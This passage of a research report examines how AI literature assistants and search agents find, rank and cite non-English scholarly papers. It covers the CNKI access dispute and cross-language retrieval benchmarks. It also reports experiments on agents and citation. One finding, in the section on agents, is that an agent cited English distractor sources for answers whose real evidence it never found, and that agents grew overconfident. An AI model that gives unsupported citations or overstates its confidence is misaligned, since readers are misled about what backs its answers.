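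The suspension probably explains little of what foreign assistants lack today. OpenAlex had almost stopped receiving papers from CNKI by 2016, seven years before the suspension. Restoring access didn't help the assistants much either, because a university's subscription lets its students and staff read CNKI but does not let Elicit or Ai2 copy the articles into an index.

### The Metaso dispute and CNKI's own assistant

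CNKI has also objected to a Chinese company's use of its records. In August 2024, its operator sent an infringement notice to the start-up behind the AI search engine Metaso, according to MLex's *Chinese academic-database giant CNKI alleges AI startup infringed rights over literature data* (2024). The start-up, backed by the financial technology company Ant Group, published the notice on its WeChat account. The notice was 28 pages long, according to Zhu's *Copyright in the AI era*.

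The complaint concerned bibliographic data and abstracts, which most foreign assistants depend on. If CNKI is right, an assistant would need its permission even to list a paper or show its abstract. This is only one company's allegation, and neither MLex nor Zhu reports a court ruling on it. But it may well discourage other companies from indexing CNKI, even if CNKI turns out to be wrong about the law.

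CNKI was building its own assistant at the time. A user manual from CNKI (2024), dated a month after the notice, describes a tool that answers questions, draws mind maps, writes literature overviews, discusses single papers and lets users select the papers it writes from. According to Zhejiang University's *Notice on the Trial Access to the CNKI AI*, the assistant searches the entire CNKI database and gives the source of its answers. An earlier notice, Zhejiang University's *Notice on the Trial Access to CNKI Total Database AI Enhanced Retrieval*, describes a search that matches questions in everyday language to individual paragraphs.

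A student at Zhejiang can therefore ask CNKI's assistant a question and get a paragraph from the middle of a Chinese article. Someone who asks Elicit the same question can get, at best, the article's abstract, and only if CNKI's records reached OpenAlex or Semantic Scholar by some other route. The difference is larger for dissertations, which Elicit excludes. The university's notices announce a trial of CNKI's assistant but don't evaluate how well it searches.

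### Tests in more than one language

In *AI literature review systems* (May 2025), Moulaison-Sandy, Castaño-Muñoz and colleagues tested four commercial tools on research about e-reading in English and Spanish. They chose this topic because the two literatures barely connect. Authors writing in English use "remediation" for the way a new medium reworks an older one. Authors writing in Spanish discuss the same process in the move from printed to digital books, but they do not use the word *remediación* or cite the English works that introduced the term. Neither searching for the term nor following references from the English papers would find their work.

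One member of the team learned each tool thoroughly, then demonstrated the paid version to the others, who discussed every score until they agreed. Each demonstration began with a request for a one-page review of e-reading in Spanish and English.

| Tool | Over 500 words | Can limit sources by language | Can limit sources by date | Can limit sources to peer-reviewed work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scite | Yes | No | Yes | No |
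| OpenRead | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Jenni.ai | No | No | No | No |
| Wisio | No | No | Somewhat | No |

Scite did best overall and could write its review in English or Spanish, but only OpenRead let users choose the language of the sources. These criteria concern what users can control, so the scores do not show what share of the relevant Spanish papers each tool found. The test also covered only one topic, and all four products may have changed since.

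Lahrsow and Baumgarten's overview covers many more tools but assesses them less systematically. It reports the personal assessments of a seven-member library team, without a fixed set of questions or any counts of papers found. The team concluded that most of the tools work best for English open-access papers in the life and natural sciences and have trouble with non-English books, especially if these are behind a paywall or belong to the humanities, social sciences, theology or law. The effect of language is hard to separate from the other obstacles, since an English law book behind a paywall would cause trouble too.

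The team makes an exception for Google Scholar Labs, which it recommends for non-English literature because the tool searches all of Google Scholar. That is reasonable given the database's size, but Google Scholar has gaps too, as Amano's missing Japanese papers showed. Some entries in the overview are also incomplete or out of date. Of the 15 tools, the overview lists a language filter only for ORKG Ask, a German tool for open-access papers, but Keenious also lets users choose a language. The entry for Elicit still lists Semantic Scholar as its only source.

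Very few other tests exist. Moulaison-Sandy and colleagues knew of no earlier systematic assessment of such tools in any language, and theirs appears to be the only published study that gave several commercial assistants the same bilingual task. Nobody seems to have measured the recall of Elicit, Consensus or Scopus AI by language.

A librarian could do part of this with little effort by taking a random sample of papers from J-STAGE or CNKI and entering each exact title, in its original language, into every assistant. This would give a rough estimate of P(indexed) without anyone having to judge relevance. The estimate would be too low for any assistant whose search model handles only English, because such a model could fail to match a Japanese title even if the paper were in its index.

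## Can an English query find a paper written in another language?

An assistant can use an indexed paper only if a search returns it, and a question in English usually leads to searches in English. Cross-language retrieval means searching in one language for documents in another. In tests with English queries on French and Chinese abstracts, the best dense retrievers did almost as well as with same-language queries, while lexical search did badly without translation. But each of those collections was in a single language. In a mixed index, a paper in another language also has to outrank English ones, and search models tend to favour documents in the language of the query.

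### Three ways to bridge two languages

A search engine can translate the query, translate the documents, or place both in one shared numerical space.

Software can translate the English query into French, for example, and the search engine then matches it with French documents in the ordinary way. This takes little computation because a query is short, and engineers can switch to a better translator without changing the index. But a few keywords give the translator very little context. Valentini and colleagues describe a search for "beck, cosmopolitanism, culture", in which Beck is the surname of a social scientist. The translator rendered it as *appel*, the French for "call", and the search missed the relevant article. It also turned Goose Bay, a Canadian town, into "Baie aux Oies", a name that French authors don't use.

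Software can also translate the whole collection into English in advance, so that an English query searches the translations. An abstract provides context that a query lacks, so the same translator treated Beck as a name in the abstract. Translating a whole index takes much more computation than translating queries, but it only has to be done once.

Machine translation can still get technical terms wrong. *NeuCLIRTech* (Lawrie, Mayfield and colleagues, 2026) reproduces Google's 2023 translation of a Chinese chemistry abstract about a compound for making chiral auxiliaries, which chemists use to control which mirror-image form of a molecule a reaction produces. The Chinese word for "chiral" contains the character for "hand", and the translation reads "multi-hand assistant". A search for "chiral auxiliary" will not match those words. Newer translators probably do better.

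A dense retriever trained on several languages represents queries and papers in a shared space, so it needs no translation. It fails if it was trained on too little text in a language or cannot process its script. Embeddings also partly reflect a text's language, so two English texts on different subjects may be closer together than an English and a French text on the same subject. This hardly matters if every document is in French, because all of them are at the same disadvantage for an English query.

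### French abstracts and English keywords

Valentini and colleagues compared all three methods on CLIRudit, their collection of 16,389 French abstracts from 124 journals. They made 357,710 queries from every combination of three English keywords that authors had given the same article. An article counted as relevant if its keywords included all three in the query. For 99.3 per cent of the queries, only one article was relevant, so recall at 100 is nearly the same as the share of queries that returned the relevant article in the first 100 results.

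| Search method | Recall at 100, no translation | Queries machine-translated into French | Abstracts machine-translated into English | Human English versions of the abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.416 | 0.706 | 0.832 | 0.861 |
| SPLADE++ (lexical search that adds related words) | 0.604 | 0.753 | 0.864 | 0.875 |
| BGE-M3 (multilingual dense retriever) | 0.811 | 0.819 | 0.840 | 0.852 |
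| NV-Embed-v2 (large dense retriever) | 0.895 | 0.889 | 0.892 | 0.894 |

BM25 only matches words, but it found the right article for 42 per cent of the queries without any translation. It can match keywords that are the same in both languages, such as names, acronyms and Latin terms. Machine translation of the abstracts doubled that share, and even a tiny translation model with 75 million parameters raised it to 78.9 per cent.

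NV-Embed-v2's developers trained it for search almost entirely on English data, but it did as well on the French abstracts as on the human English versions. It only ranked the results slightly worse in French. Its nDCG score for the first ten results was 0.616 in French and 0.634 in English, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives more credit to relevant documents nearer the top.

These scores are probably higher than an assistant would achieve in practice. French is close to English, and developers have plenty of French text to train on. Every abstract in the collection is relevant to at least one query, so the search doesn't have to sift through a mass of irrelevant documents. The first 100 results make up 0.6 per cent of the collection, but would make up only 0.0001 per cent of an index of 100 million abstracts. The keywords are unlike the questions people ask an assistant, and they suit BM25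 because authors often repeat them in the abstract. Valentini and colleagues add that the larger models may have been trained on some of the abstracts. They recommend using the scores only to compare methods.

### Chinese abstracts and researchers' own questions

*Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test from TREC, a long-running series of search competitions. Systems used English queries to search 396,209 abstracts from 1,980 Chinese journals. Fifteen graduate students and a postdoctoral researcher, all able to read Chinese, wrote queries about their own fields. They then judged the abstracts that the systems ranked highest, as if they were writing the related-work section of a paper. The 71 queries in the final test had about 20 relevant abstracts each, so the task resembles a literature review much more than CLIRudit does.

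| Search method | Query | Abstracts | Recall at 100 | nDCG at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Human translation into Chinese | Original | 0.418 | 0.309 |
| BM25 | Machine translation into Chinese | Original | 0.380 | 0.257 |
| BM25 | English | Machine translation into English | 0.397 | 0.266 |
| PLAID (dense) | Human translation into Chinese | Original | 0.593 | 0.406 |
| PLAID (dense) | English | Original | 0.563 | 0.373 |
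| SEARCHER (best nDCG) | English | Original | 0.638 | 0.496 |

The highest recall at 100 in the competition was 0.644, from a system that combined several searches and reranked the results but still missed more than a third of the relevant abstracts. Language explains only a little of this shortfall. PLAID missed 44 per cent of the relevant abstracts with English queries and 41 per cent with queries a person had translated into Chinese. The rest comes from difficult questions and a weak retriever, and would also affect a Chinese reader using the same tool.

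While writing their queries, the students came across and marked 27 per cent of the relevant abstracts. They were only checking that each topic was suitable, so a thorough search would have found more. Still, software searching with an English query did far better than a quick search by someone who knows both the field and the language.

Newer models have narrowed the difference further. NeuCLIRTech combines the 110 queries from 2023 and 2024. Its best single retriever was Qwen3-Embedding, a multilingual model with 8 billion parameters, which scored 0.480 on nDCG with Chinese queries and 0.472 with English ones. With the best reranker, the scores were 0.542 and 0.533. English queries scored less than 2 per cent lower in both cases. All these scores may be somewhat low, because abstracts the judges never saw count as irrelevant.

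Some multilingual models did much worse. MILCO, which performs well on Chinese news, scored below BM25 on the scientific abstracts. A reranker from Jina left the quality of results about the same for Chinese queries but lowered it for English ones. Developers of research assistants therefore can't assume that a model labelled multilingual will handle chemistry papers written in Chinese.

When documents were translated, BM25 came close to the best dense retrievers on CLIRudit's French abstracts but fell far behind them on NeuCLIR's Chinese abstracts. *What Drives Cross-lingual Ranking?* (2025) supports the NeuCLIR result. It found that BM25 was limited even with translated documents and that multilingual models were substantially stronger. CLIRudit's keyword queries are a likely reason BM25 did better there.

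An English query may even have an advantage in a dense search. *When Does Mixing Help?* (2026) reports experiments that blended the embeddings of the same query in two languages. Adding English to a Chinese query improved search of a purely Chinese collection, whereas adding Chinese to an English query consistently worsened search of English documents. The paper attributes this to current models representing meaning best in English.

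Few other recent tests cover scientific papers. In the 2026 CheckThat! competition, systems match scientific claims from the web, written in several languages, to the publications behind them. *KhyontekAI at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes an entry that combined a dense retriever with a reranker and reports that training both for the task improved results in every language. This is encouraging for people who search in languages other than English, but it reveals less about finding non-English papers because the variety of languages is in the claims.

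### Models that could read only English

The dense retrievers in these tests work in many languages, but the standard models for representing scientific papers a few years ago did not. Ebrahimi and Church (2024), in *Since the Scientific Literature Is Multilingual, Our Models Should Be Too*, tested SciBERT, a 2019 model trained on papers from Semantic Scholar, and Specter, which builds on SciBERT to produce one embedding per paper.

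They first measured how many languages such a model would have to handle. They drew three samples of about 30 million abstracts each from Semantic Scholar in June 2023 and kept the abstracts whose language two detectors agreed on. Of these, 85.11 per cent were in English and the rest were in 50 other languages. French, Spanish, Chinese, Portuguese and Indonesian together accounted for 10.37 per cent. As in OpenAlex, a Chinese paper with an English abstract counts as English, so the true share of English papers must be lower.

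A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces anything outside that vocabulary with a single "unknown" token. In Chinese abstracts, about 93 per cent of SciBERT's tokens were unknown, compared with 0.06 per cent for XLM-R, a multilingual model. More than 60 per cent of SciBERT's tokens were also unknown in Korean, Japanese, Arabic and Hindi abstracts. Its embedding of such a paper depends on the remaining tokens, which are often numbers and names. If an English translation follows the Chinese text, the unknown tokens can use up the model's maximum input length before it reaches the English.

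Ebrahimi and Church then compared each paper's embedding with the sum of the embeddings of the works it cites, assuming that a paper should resemble its references. With Specter, the match was clearly worse for non-English papers. Two newer models, SciNCL and Specter2, did better, but neither did as well as a method that ignores the text and uses only the citation network. Ebrahimi and Church did not run any searches, so these tests are indirect.

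Ebrahimi and Church also found errors that readers could see. Semantic Scholar's website showed one-sentence summaries from a model that worked only in English. Its summary of a Japanese paper on ants and aphids in a citrus orchard described a five-year-old boy with Down's syndrome and encephalitis. The summaries of French and Spanish papers were reasonable. Ebrahimi and Church chose their examples by hand.

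Large multilingual models such as Qwen3-Embedding now outperform these models in cross-language search. They are built from general language models trained on text in many languages, so their vocabularies include Chinese and Japanese characters. An assistant that uses an English-only embedding model still has the old problem, even if its index is good. Replacing the model means computing a new embedding for every paper, so a company with 100 million papers has some reason to delay.

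### Why foreign papers slip down a mixed list

A search engine with papers in many languages has to rank them against each other. If it searches each language separately and merges the lists, a score of 0.8 for a Chinese paper may not mean the same as 0.8 for a Russian one. The NeuCLIR organisers call this the main extra difficulty in their task on a mixed collection of Chinese, Persian and Russian news, which has no English documents.

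A single model can score documents in different languages by placing them in a shared numerical space, but it may favour documents in the language of the query. *LANGSAE EDITING* (2026) measured this by taking the first 20 results for each query from a collection that held the same passages in several languages, then removing the correct answers in every language. The remaining passages were all irrelevant, so relevance could not explain a surplus in the query's language. Multilingual E5, a widely used model, favoured the query's language, and editing language information out of the embeddings reduced this preference.

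Rerankers can add to the problem. *All Languages Matter* (2026) reports that they favour both English and the language of the query. About 60 per cent of the documents selected by one popular reranker were in English or the query's language. That figure alone doesn't show a preference, because English may have had more of the relevant documents. But when the query is in English, both of the reported preferences favour English documents.

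A small preference for English can be enough to exclude a paper in another language. Suppose a paper in Portuguese would rank 40th for an English question if language made no difference, but a slight bonus for English lifts 20 less relevant English papers above it, so it ranks 60th. Asta keeps only 50 texts, so the paper would never reach its language model.

*The Cross-Lingual Cost* (2025) estimated how much retrieval accuracy falls when passages in the language of the question crowd out relevant ones in another language. Using a mixed Arabic and English collection, it compared an ordinary search with one that had to return ten passages in each language. The second search raised retrieval accuracy by 3 to 5 per cent with BGE-M3 and by about 20 per cent with multilingual E5, and did little harm when the question and answer were in the same language. The models could evidently find the right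 passages, but the ordinary search ranked them too low. BGE-M3 may have been less affected because some of its training examples mixed languages, while each of multilingual E5's was in a single language.

A quota works less well for a scientific index, because 20 places are too few for 50 languages. The size of the effect in scientific search is also uncertain, because these experiments concern general search and question answering, and the scientific collections, CLIRudit and NeuCLIRTech, contain no English papers to rank against the foreign ones. A good test would add several million English abstracts to NeuCLIRTech, repeat the 110 queries and have judges assess the English results too.

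### Why citation counts make it worse

Some assistants, including OpenScholar, also rank papers by citation count. Papers in languages other than English tend to have low counts, partly because English papers rarely cite them and partly because databases don't record many of the citations they do get.

Saier, Färber and Tsereteli (2021), in *Cross-lingual citations in English papers*, searched 39.7 million references in more than a million English papers in physics, mathematics and computer science for notes such as "(in Russian)". They found 33,290 references with such a note, or 0.08 per cent of the total. One paper in 66 had at least one. More than two-thirds of these references were to work in Russian, but the Russian share was falling and the Chinese share was rising.

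The true share is much higher than 0.08 per cent, because authors seldom add such a note for languages in the Latin alphabet. When Saier and colleagues checked 5,000 references by hand, only one of the 33 French references had a note, and none of the 27 German ones did. Of the 2,263 references that gave a title, 75 (3.3 per cent) were to works in languages other than English. In *Citing Foreign Language Sources*, Bertin and Atanassova (2023) identified the language of titles in 109.8 million references, mostly from English papers across many fields, and found that 2.2 per cent were not in English. That share has grown since 2000, largely because of references in Spanish and Portuguese. Both estimates probably miss works that authors cite under a translated title.

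The share of references to works in other languages varies widely by field. Saier and colleagues cite earlier studies that found a share of 21.3 per cent in four English-language humanities journals and 8.5 per cent in a set of psychology articles, though those studies covered only a few hundred articles each.

Many of the citations come from people who speak the language. Where Saier and colleagues could identify the citing author's country, 37 per cent of the marked references were to works in that country's main language, and 26 per cent came from English-speaking countries. For works in Portuguese, 86 per cent of the references came from countries where Portuguese is the main language. The foreign works seem to serve the same purpose in an argument as English ones. About 75 per cent of the sentences citing them did so for background, about the same share as for English works cited in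 the same papers. A paper may therefore have few citations because few researchers can read it, rather than because it is less useful to those who can.

Databases then fail to link many of these citations to the cited papers. In *A Large-Scale Analysis of Cross-Lingual Citations in English Papers*, Saier and Färber tried to match the references to records in the Microsoft Academic Graph, a large database that Microsoft has since discontinued. They succeeded with 42.6 per cent of all references but only 11.2 per cent of those marked as being in another language. One cause is that authors translate titles themselves. For example, a reference to "Hierarchy of reversible logic elements with memory" had no match because the database listed the paper only under its Japanese title. Other authors write a Japanese or Russian title in Roman letters, which also prevents a match.

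At those rates, if English papers cited a Japanese work and an English work 100 times each, the database would record about 11 citations for the Japanese work and 43 for the English one. These figures somewhat exaggerate the gap for papers in the index, since some references failed to match only because the database had no record of the cited work. An assistant that ranks by citations would still place the Japanese paper lower, even though researchers had cited both equally often.

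## Do AI agents use foreign-language evidence once it is within reach?

AI agents can usually answer an English question from documents in another language when given the documents, but they often miss such documents when they have to find them among English ones. In the most thorough experiment so far, the best agent answered 65 per cent of difficult questions when the evidence was in English, and 42 per cent when nearly all of it was in other languages. Most of that drop seems to happen during the search. Language models are also somewhat less likely to cite a source that isn't in the language of the question.

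### The same questions with translated evidence

In *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) started from BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 English questions that usually take many searches to answer. Agents search a fixed collection of web documents instead of the live web. People have verified which documents contain the evidence for each question. The collection also has distractors, which look relevant but lack the answer.

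Lu and colleagues changed only the language of the evidence, using GPT-5.4 to translate the documents into 11 languages and keeping English as a twelfth. The questions and distractors stayed in English. In one version, all the evidence for a question is in a single language, with 69 or 70 questions per language. In the other, the 5,040 evidence documents are spread evenly and at random over the 12 languages, so one question may need documents in several. About a twelfth of the evidence is still in English in both versions, so the results slightly understate the effect of translation.

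The team tested four agents and reported a fifth, Tongyi DeepResearch, separately because it did not state its confidence reliably. These results use Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the best of five retrievers. Recall here means the share of the evidence documents that came up in any of an agent's searches.

| Agent | Accuracy, English evidence | Accuracy, mixed languages | Accuracy, one language per question | Recall, English evidence | Recall, one language per question |
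|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.70% | 48.80% | 42.29% | 72.77% | 53.82% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 39.64% | 26.14% | 25.06% | 58.12% | 44.97% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 38.55% | 18.19% | 17.95% | 43.14% | 26.74% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 38.07% | 14.58% | 15.18% | 48.19% | 28.85% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 32.89% | 12.05% | 11.93% | 42.91% | 23.95% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy in the one-language version is 39.6 per cent without the 70 questions whose evidence stayed in English. The weaker agents lost a larger share of their accuracy. GPT-OSS-20B kept only 36 per cent of its accuracy in the one-language version, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 65 per cent. Tongyi DeepResearch was barely better than Qwen3.6 in English but kept 63 per cent, perhaps because its developers trained it specifically for this kind of research.

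The agents also became worse at judging their own answers. Calibration error, the mismatch between an agent's stated confidence and how often it is right, rose from 11.9 to 19.4 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the one-language version, and from 42.5 to 57.5 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B. Agents searched more when the evidence was in other languages (DeepSeek-V4-Pro went from 28.5 to 34.9 searches per question), but this did not make up for the loss.

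Citations got worse too. DeepSeek-V4-Pro cited sources in 88 per cent of its answers when the evidence was in English, but in 74 per cent in the one-language version. The share of its citations that pointed to real evidence fell from 86 to 71 per cent, and for GPT-OSS-120B that share fell from 51 to 26 per cent.

Lu and colleagues examined the 248 questions in the one-language version for which GPT-OSS-120B cited only wrong sources. For 164 of them, its searches never returned any of the evidence, and it cited English distractors instead. A reader of such an answer would see plausible English sources and no sign that anything was missing.

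### Differences between languages

In the one-language version, accuracy varied widely between languages. The last column shows how Qwen3.6 did when the researchers gave it all the evidence directly.

| Language of the evidence | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, accuracy | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, recall | Qwen3.6, accuracy when searching | Qwen3.6, accuracy when given the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 71% | 75% | 43% | 93% |
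| German | 58% | 71% | 28% | 94% |
| Portuguese | 57% | 60% | 23% | 96% |
| Chinese | 51% | 57% | 16% | 91% |
| French | 51% | 59% | 26% | 97% |
| Korean | 42% | 47% | 10% | 86% |
| Spanish | 42% | 64% | 22% | 90% |
| Swahili | 35% | 51% | 17% | 90% |
| Wolof | 32% | 43% | 14% | 87% |
| Yoruba | 25% | 44% | 7% | 94% |
| Zulu | 23% | 34% | 4% | 78% |
| Japanese | 20% | 40% | 4% | 74% |

Each language has only about 70 questions, so these percentages could easily be off by ten points, and the questions differ between languages. The difference between French and Spanish may therefore mean nothing. The low results for Japanese are harder to dismiss because every agent in the main comparison did badly on the Japanese questions.

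The four African languages have much less text online than the others, and agents found less of the evidence in them. But Qwen3.6 could read them almost as well as the others. When given the evidence, it answered 87 per cent of the questions in the African languages and 90 per cent in the seven other translated languages.

Poor translation does not explain the Japanese results. Bilingual experts rated the accuracy of 200 translated documents per language on a scale from 1 to 5, and the averages ranged from 4.10 for Zulu to 4.89 for Portuguese. Japanese scored higher than Yoruba (4.44 versus 4.12), yet Qwen3.6 did far better with the Yoruba documents than with the Japanese ones.

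Translated names may be part of the explanation. The researchers told GPT-5.4 to translate everything, including proper nouns, so an American surname in a Japanese document probably appears in Japanese characters, which an English search for the name would not match. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro searched with BM25, which only matches words, it found less than 7 per cent of the evidence in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, but 12 to 25 per cent in the translated languages that use the Latin alphabet.

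Scientific papers in Japanese or Chinese may be easier to find than these translations because they often keep species names, gene names and chemical formulas in Latin letters. But they may also be harder to find, because a translation follows the wording of an English original, while researchers writing in their own language may describe the same idea in quite different terms, as in the Spanish research on e-reading that never uses the word *remediación*. The test could therefore overstate or understate the loss for real papers.

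### Handing agents the evidence

To separate searching from reading, Lu and colleagues ran an oracle test, in which they gave three of the agents all the evidence for each question, with no search. If language affected only the search, accuracy would be the same whatever language the evidence was in.

| Agent | Searching, English evidence | Searching, one language per question | Share kept | Given the evidence, English | Given the evidence, one language per question | Share kept |
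|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 32.89% | 11.93% | 36% | 90.36% | 77.59% | 86% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 38.07% | 15.18% | 40% | 94.70% | 85.28% | 90% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 38.55% | 17.95% | 47% | 93.86% | 89.16% | 95% |

Accuracy still fell by 4 to 13 points across the two translated versions, so the agents have some trouble reading foreign-language evidence, but finding it is the bigger problem. GPT-OSS-20B retains 86 per cent of its accuracy in the reading step and 36 per cent over the whole process, which implies that it retains about 42 per cent in the search step. The same calculation gives 44 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B and 49 per cent for Qwen3.6. This split is rough because reading a complete set of evidence is easier than piecing an answer together from scattered search results.

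GPT-OSS-20B lost 21 points when searching and 13 when given the evidence. Misreading accounts for less than 13 of the 21 points lost when searching, because an agent that seldom finds the evidence has few chances to misread it.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has no oracle test result, but two of its other results allow a rough comparison. With BM25 and English evidence, it found 51 per cent of the evidence and answered 45 per cent of the questions. With the better retriever and the one-language version, it found 54 per cent and answered 42 per cent. The language of the evidence made little difference when the model found about the same amount of it.

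Lu and colleagues also tested whether the mixture of languages was lowering the agents' accuracy. They translated the instructions and questions into the language of the evidence and retested two agents with the same evidence. Accuracy fell further, from 77.6 to 71.7 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B and from 85.3 to 79.9 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B. These models apparently follow instructions best in English, even when the evidence is in another language.

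### More effort and longer queries

An agent that misses foreign-language documents might find them with more reasoning and searching. Lu and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of reasoning effort, which also changed how often it searched.

| Effort | Searches per question, one-language version | Accuracy, English evidence | Accuracy, one language per question | Recall, one language per question |
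|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.0 | 15.18% | 4.94% | 9.33% |
| Medium | 14.2 | 32.89% | 11.93% | 23.95% |
| High | 28.7 | 36.02% | 15.18% | 33.44% |

With high effort and about 29 searches, the agent answered exactly as many questions from foreign evidence as it did from English evidence with low effort and two searches. It did no better even though it had found 33 per cent of the foreign evidence, compared with 18 per cent of the English evidence. This small model therefore seems to have trouble both finding and combining foreign evidence.

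The second approach made the queries more informative. Before each search, an agent writes out its reasoning about what it has found and still needs. Lu and colleagues added this reasoning to the query. This raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 11.9 to 14.6 per cent in the one-language version and from 12.1 to 14.1 per cent in the mixed version, with slightly fewer searches.

Gains this small might not recur, since the researchers ran each configuration only once. Accuracy on English evidence also rose, from 32.9 to 36.1 per cent, so the gap hardly narrowed. The large drops between English and translated evidence are much more reliable, because they appear for every agent and are several times bigger than chance would produce with 830 questions.

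### Why agents do worse than a keyword search

These results seem to contradict the keyword experiments on French abstracts, in which the best retriever did as well with French text as with English. The most important difference is probably that the French collection held no English documents, whereas in Lu's collection the translated evidence has to outrank English distractors.

The results for multilingual E5, a retriever known to favour the query's language, support this explanation. When GPT-OSS-20B used it, recall fell by more than four-fifths, from 24.3 per cent with English evidence to 4.4 per cent in the one-language version. Recall fell by three-quarters with BM25, which matches only words, and by 44 per cent with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Multilingual E5 can match meanings across languages, so its larger loss than BM25's suggests that English distractors were outranking the evidence.

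Researchers disagree about whether retrievers favour English or the language of the query. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* that earlier studies mistook an abundance of English evidence for a preference for English. In their data, 73 per cent of the questions had their evidence in English Wikipedia, while no other language they list reached 2 per cent.

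They used a statistical model to remove the effects of where the evidence was, how large each language's collection was and whether the topic was local. After this, the strong preference for English mostly disappeared, leaving largely a preference for documents in the query's own language. In their table, however, English documents still scored slightly higher than own-language documents for queries in French, Italian and Spanish. The preference for English also remained clear for English queries, where English documents scored 50.1 and documents in the seven other languages scored between 35 and 41.

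The tasks also differ. A keyword query usually had to find only one article, but Lu's questions have about six evidence documents each, and an agent often needs the first to know what to search for next. Small losses then accumulate. Suppose a question needs three documents, and the agent finds each with a probability of 90 per cent in English and 75 per cent in another language. It would find all three 73 per cent of the time in English but only 42 per cent in the other language. (These probabilities are invented.)

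The French results were also a poor guide to what would happen with Japanese or Zulu.

Lu and colleagues did not report a version with translated distractors, which would have shown how much of the loss comes from competition from English documents. Their test is more realistic in this respect, because an AI research assistant searching a mostly English index faces the same kind of competition. But their questions each have one exact answer, while a literature review can still be useful if it misses a few papers, so the fall in recall is a better guide to the effect on reviews than the fall in accuracy. In the one-language version, the five agents found 56 to 77 per cent as much of the evidence as they did in English.

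### Which document does a model cite?

A model that has retrieved sources in several languages still has to choose which to cite. *Linguistic Nepotism* (Ki, Carpuat and colleagues, 2026) measured how language affects this choice by changing only the language of one document.

The study used 270 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, each paired with a few relevant English documents. OpenAI's o3 model wrote a short answer to each question, citing one document per sentence. Three other models picked the document that best supported each sentence, and a separate program checked that the cited document implied it. These checks left 792 sentences with a reliable citation.

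The researchers gave each tested model the question, the numbered documents and one of these sentences, ending in an open bracket where the citation number belongs. They recorded which number the model considered most likely to come next. They then replaced the correct document with a machine translation, left the others in English and repeated the test. Citation accuracy for a language ℓ is

Acc(ℓ) = (1/n) × Σ 1[ĉᵢ(ℓ) = cᵢ]

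Here n is the number of sentences, cᵢ is the correct document number for sentence i, and ĉᵢ(ℓ) is the model's most likely number when the correct document is in language ℓ. The bracketed term is 1 if the two numbers match and 0 otherwise. The language preference is Acc(ℓ) − Acc(English), which is negative if the model cites the English version more reliably.

| Model | English | Spanish | French | Chinese | Korean | Swahili |
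|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.4% | 62.1% | 62.9% | 59.9% | 61.7% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.6% | 51.9% | 48.4% | 49.2% | 49.7% | 30.4% |
| Aya 23 8B | 60.0% | 49.1% | 48.5% | 46.3% | 42.2% | 22.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 83.0% | 77.4% | 76.0% | 73.5% | 70.3% | 54.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 86.2% | 80.2% | 79.0% | 75.4% | 77.5% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.9% | 76.0% | 77.4% | 74.1% | 69.2% | 67.3% |

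Every model did best with English. Accuracy dropped by an average of about 8 points for Spanish, 9 for French, 18 for Bengali and 24 for Swahili. The drop was usually largest when the correct document was in the middle of the list, where models tend to overlook things anyway. For Spanish, French, Russian, Chinese and Korean, the three larger models kept 81 to 93 per cent of their English accuracy.

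A preference for English documents explains only part of the drop. When Ki and colleagues translated the other documents as well, leaving no English ones to prefer, accuracy only partly recovered. For Korean, Llama 3.3's accuracy rose from 69.2 to 75.9 per cent, still ten points below its English result. The remaining difference probably reflects the difficulty of matching an English sentence to a Korean text.

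Machine translation may also contribute. Across individual documents, the researchers found almost no link between translation quality and citation accuracy. But very bad translations evidently lower accuracy. When they repeated the experiment with a second translation program, whose Arabic was much worse, Llama 3.1's drop for Arabic grew from 8 to 43 points.

### The question's own language, and irrelevant documents

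When a question is not in English, models can favour sources in the language of the question over English ones. Ki and colleagues translated the questions into eight languages and had o3 write new answers from translated documents. In 28 of 48 combinations of model and language, accuracy was highest when the correct document was in the language of the question and the others were in English. They found the same preference with questions and documents originally written in those languages. A researcher who asks in Korean may therefore get answers that favour Korean sources, even though the same models favour English sources when asked in English.

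The paper claims that models sometimes cite an irrelevant English document instead of a relevant foreign one. The researchers tested this with 231 questions, each with one relevant and one irrelevant document. One question was how long the Omo River in Ethiopia is. The model cited an English document that only describes where the river begins, instead of a Korean one that gives its length as 760 kilometres.

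Such mistakes happen but are not very common. Relevance mattered much more than language, but when the relevant document was in another language and the irrelevant one in English, accuracy fell in 41 of the 48 combinations. The average drop over all 48 was 3.6 points. Llama 3.3's accuracy fell from 97.4 per cent to between 92.6 and 96.1 per cent. The largest drop was 17 points, for Aya 23 with Swahili, a language that its developers don't list as supported.

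A small experiment with full reports had a similar result. Llama 3.3 wrote reports from Chinese, Persian and Russian documents, with either all of them translated into English or one language left untranslated. Citations fully supported 34 per cent of the sentences when everything was in English. This fell to 28 per cent with the Chinese documents untranslated, 23 per cent with the Russian and 13 per cent with the Persian.

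All six models have open weights, which the main measurement requires, and are much weaker than the best current models. The larger ones were not consistently less affected, so it is hard to predict from this study how a frontier model would behave.

### When sources disagree

A later study with the same lead author included stronger models. Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where's Waldo?*, gave eight models a Wikipedia article in English and its counterpart in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali. They asked questions in both English and the other language about facts too recent for the models to have learned in training.

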